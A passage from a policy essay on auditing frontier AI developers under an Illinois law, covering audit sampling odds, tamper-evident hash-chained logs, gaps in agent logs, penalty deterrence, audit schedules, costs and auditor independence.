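where N is the number of records, D the number of defective ones, n the number the auditor draws, and C(a, b) the number of ways to choose b records from a. With N = 200, D = 20 and n = 20, the chance is about 89%.

If the developer has enough notice to repair 15 of the 20 defective records, the auditor's chance of finding at least one of the remaining 5 falls to about 41%. To get back to 89%, the auditor would have to read 71 records instead of 20. Outsiders would also get a less accurate picture of the year, because only one record in 40 would be defective instead of one in ten.

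| Arrangement | Chance of finding a defective record |
|---|---|
| Surprise date, auditor draws the sample | 89% |
| Two weeks' notice, auditor draws the sample on the day | 41% |
| Two weeks' notice, with a list of the 20 records | Almost zero |
| Surprise date, developer picks the records | Zero, if it knows which are defective |

A random sample of 20 will contain about two defective records on average. Staff who have time to repair 15 can repair those two if the auditor tells them which records to prepare. An unannounced visit doesn't help either if the developer chooses the files. In this example, an auditor who announces the date but keeps the sample secret does much better than one who arrives unannounced and accepts whatever staff hand over.

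### Logs that staff can't secretly rewrite

Announcing an audit weakens it much less if the auditor can detect repairs made after the notice. In a hash-chained log, each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone changes entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. They could hide the change by recalculating entry 41 and every later entry, so the developer also needs to give the latest fingerprint to an outsider at regular intervals. This is called a checkpoint, and the nuclear inspectors' mailbox works in a similar way.

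If the developer deposits a checkpoint every Friday, staff who hear on Tuesday about an audit can secretly rewrite only what they have logged since Friday. *Mandato* (2026), a design for recording AI agents' actions, adds time stamps from an outside service to its checkpoints. If the service meets certain EU requirements, the law presumes that the checkpoints are intact. The time stamp should also predate any disagreement, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends for decisions on public grants.

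In the sampling example, staff could still repair 15 records before the audit, but each repair would now have a date. If a test finished in June and someone signed it off in November, the auditor could see that the signature was late. All 20 defects would be visible again, and the chance of finding at least one would return to 89%. The auditor has to treat a late repair as a breach of the original duty, even while giving the developer credit for fixing the record.

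Logs of this kind need little computing time. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) tests a small software library that records an event in tens of microseconds, so a million events would take less than two minutes of computing. The library flagged every change Nakrani introduced in 2,000 trials, as the method more or less guarantees. Connecting a developer's existing systems to such a log would probably take far more work than running it.

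### Events that nobody logged

A hash chain protects the entries in a log but doesn't show whether any are missing. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another logging system for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical company whose AI agent sends emails. The agent's log is intact and lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail server lists four. The auditor can discover the discrepancy only because the mail server, which the agent doesn't control, keeps a separate record.

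Second records of this kind are rare. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen software frameworks for running AI agents and found that each framework is the only writer of its own record. In an experiment Zhao reports, a hash chain over such a log flagged none of 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the framework flagged all 28. This matters for audits of AI developers because agents increasingly run tests and write code for them.

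For evaluation records, the second source could be the system that allocates computing time. If it shows 230 test runs and the developer hands over 200 records, the auditor should ask about the other 30 before drawing a sample. In Zhao's model, a record kept by another team counts as independent. That is reasonable for an audit of one team, but an auditor checking a whole company would want a record from outside the company, such as a cloud provider's bill.

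Zhao also distinguishes the evidence needed to confirm a claim from the evidence needed to refute it. One proven release without a required approval refutes the claim that a committee approved every release, while confirming the claim requires evidence that covers all the releases. If a necessary log is missing, Zhao would have the auditor call the claim undecidable, name the missing record, and report its loss as a separate finding. A developer that loses its logs then can't get a clean report, but the auditor doesn't have to accuse it of a breach that may not have happened.

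A fingerprint of a record is of little use once the developer has deleted the record. Illinois will require developers to keep the audit report but not the logs behind it. A better rule would require them to keep the logs until an auditor has reviewed them and a second team has had time to recheck the work. Keeping logs for twelve months would not be long enough in Illinois, where two annual audits could take place almost two years apart. The duty also has to apply at all times, because a developer that only has to keep logs after receiving notice of an audit can delete unfavorable ones beforehand.

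Some logs contain personal data or dangerous answers that a developer shouldn't share widely. In *Mandato*, the log stores a fingerprint in place of each sensitive value, and the developer can reveal the value later if an auditor needs it.

If logs are complete and protected, the auditor could give months of notice for evaluation records and release decisions without losing much. There is still a strong case for unannounced audits of live settings and work practices, because a log can show that a committee met but not whether anyone there read the results.

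### What the Illinois penalty is worth per week

With one surprise audit a year, Illinois's maximum penalty of $3 million for a repeated violation deters only shortcuts worth less than about $58,000 a week. The $1 million maximum for a first violation deters only those worth less than about $19,000 a week.

Both figures depend on the auditor making a new draw every week, seeing only current conduct and always detecting the violation. They also depend on the attorney general suing every time, the court counting one violation and imposing the maximum fine, and the developer losing nothing else. Some of these assumptions make the law look stronger than it is. If the auditor noticed only half the violations, the $58,000 would fall to $29,000. Others make the law look weaker, because a court might count several violations and customers might leave.

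Being caught would have to cost the developer $15.6 million to deter the shortcut in the earlier example, which was worth $300,000 a week. That is $12.6 million more than the fine. The extra loss is about 2.5% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. A few large customers could cause it by leaving, but nobody knows whether they would. The auditor could instead come more often. If the $3 million fine were the only loss, the weekly chance of an audit would have to be 10%, or about five audits a year.

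### A year of audits at one developer

A sensible audit schedule for a developer with three major releases a year could combine an announced review, random requests for records, and visits after certain events.

The full review runs for three weeks every March, on dates known in advance, and covers the whole period since the last one. Specialists repeat some of the tests, interview staff and examine how the company makes decisions. The developer also knows the subjects beforehand and can have the right models and people ready, but the auditor chooses which records to sample only on arrival.

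A draw every Monday gives a 1-in-13 chance that the auditor will make a random request for records that week. This averages four requests a year, and the chance of a year with none is under 2%. In each request, the auditor names 20 records and asks to see one live setting, such as the list of people who can open the weights. Staff have four hours to provide the records and must show the setting immediately.

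The auditor may raise the 1-in-13 chance of a random request after finding problems but may never lower it, even in the week after the March review or after another random request. Pausing inspections after each one, as in the model of Varas and colleagues, would suit qualities that last but not staff habits.

With four random checks a year, the $3 million penalty is worth about $231,000 a week under the same assumptions. That is still too little to deter the $300,000 shortcut, but an additional loss of $0.9 million would now be enough, down from $12.6 million. More frequent checks therefore make reputation a much more effective deterrent, though they can't fully make up for a low penalty.

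Releases, incidents and whistleblower reports can each trigger an extra visit. The auditor examines every major release on a day drawn at random from the eight weeks after launch, so the developer can't work out the exact day from the launch date. These checks come too late to stop a dangerous release, so an outside evaluator still has to run any test that must happen before launch, usually by appointment.

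After a serious incident, the auditor arrives within three days, and the developer must preserve all relevant logs in the meantime. A developer would have a reason to report fewer incidents if only its own reports led to visits. The auditor should therefore also respond to incidents reported by customers or journalists, and the penalty should be higher if the developer knew about an incident and didn't report it. Gomez and colleagues suggest other triggers for internal audits, including a release without the required sign-offs and unexpected gaps in monitoring. They expect a short, focused review to take six to eight weeks, so the work would continue well after the auditor's first visit.

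Audit requests prompted by whistleblowers have to look like the others, or the developer will know that someone has talked. Suppose the auditor makes four random requests a year, and complaints lead to one extra request every two years. If the requests all look alike, the developer can infer only an 11% chance that any particular one came from a complaint. The auditor would also have to ask for some unrelated records, because a request about one team of three people could still expose the whistleblower.

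The Illinois General Assembly's law protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents when they report dangers to the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to the outside auditor, but an audit contract could offer similar protection for those.

### Cost and scarce auditors

The March review is roughly an AAL-2 audit, for which Brundage and colleagues estimate $1 million or more. The other visits add about 84 auditor days a year:

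- four random requests, each taking two people three days;
- three release checks, each taking two people five days;
- two visits after incidents or complaints, each taking three people five days.

At an invented rate of $3,000 a day, that comes to about $250,000. The number of staff days is also a guess, but the extra cost looks modest for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Gomez and colleagues warn of the burden on the developer's staff, who have to find documents and attend interviews. This burden stays small because the random requests are for existing records and most interviews wait until March.

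These extra visits to twelve developers would take about 1,000 auditor days a year, the work of five people full time. The scarcest auditors are specialists who can judge tests of a model's biological or hacking ability. Most checks of sign-offs, access lists and incident registers need only ordinary auditing and computer security skills, so the specialists can concentrate on the announced reviews and the releases.

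Random draws will sometimes produce several requests in one week. If a single body served all twelve developers and could handle three random requests at a time, it would exceed that limit about once every two years. It could borrow staff for those weeks. Postponing a request would be worse, because developers might learn that busy weeks are safe from new requests.

### Tip-offs and friendly auditors

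Drawing dates every Monday instead of planning the year in January prevents anyone from leaking next month's dates, because they don't exist yet. Requesting records by secure link also avoids the hotel bookings and visitor passes that can give away a visit. Four hours is still long enough for one team to warn another, so the auditor should request all the records at the same time.

An auditor can also check afterwards whether word of random requests leaked. If records from the days just before the requests are consistently better than those from other days, staff may have known about the requests in advance.

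An auditor who favors the developer can defeat the purpose of the schedule by asking for easy records or excusing what it finds. To prevent this, a separate body could make the weekly draw, select the records and publish the number of requests each year. Before anyone opens a file, the auditor and that body should also agree on what counts as a failure. They might count a single release without an approval, however good the developer's explanation. The Gujarat trial suggests paying auditors from a central fund and having a second team recheck some of their work.

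Independence rules from other industries may not fit such a small market. Brundage and colleagues note that these rules typically cap the share of an auditor's income that may come from one client at 10% or 15%. If all clients paid the same, a firm would need at least seven to stay below 15%. With twelve frontier developers, only one firm could reach seven without taking other work. Auditors could find more clients among smaller AI companies, but they would have to avoid selling consultancy to the developers they audit.

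### Legal limits on entry

The schedule relies mainly on requests for records, partly because auditors have weak rights to enter a developer's offices. In Illinois, the developer may insist that the auditor read material on its premises. A permanent reading room with a working login would keep arrangements for the visit from giving the developer a week's notice. The auditor and developer can agree once a year on managed access rules for the most sensitive files.

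Unannounced checks of staffing and live settings need broader access. A private auditor can't get a warrant, so the contract has to grant access to named places and systems for the whole year and require the auditor to report any refusal to a regulator the same day.
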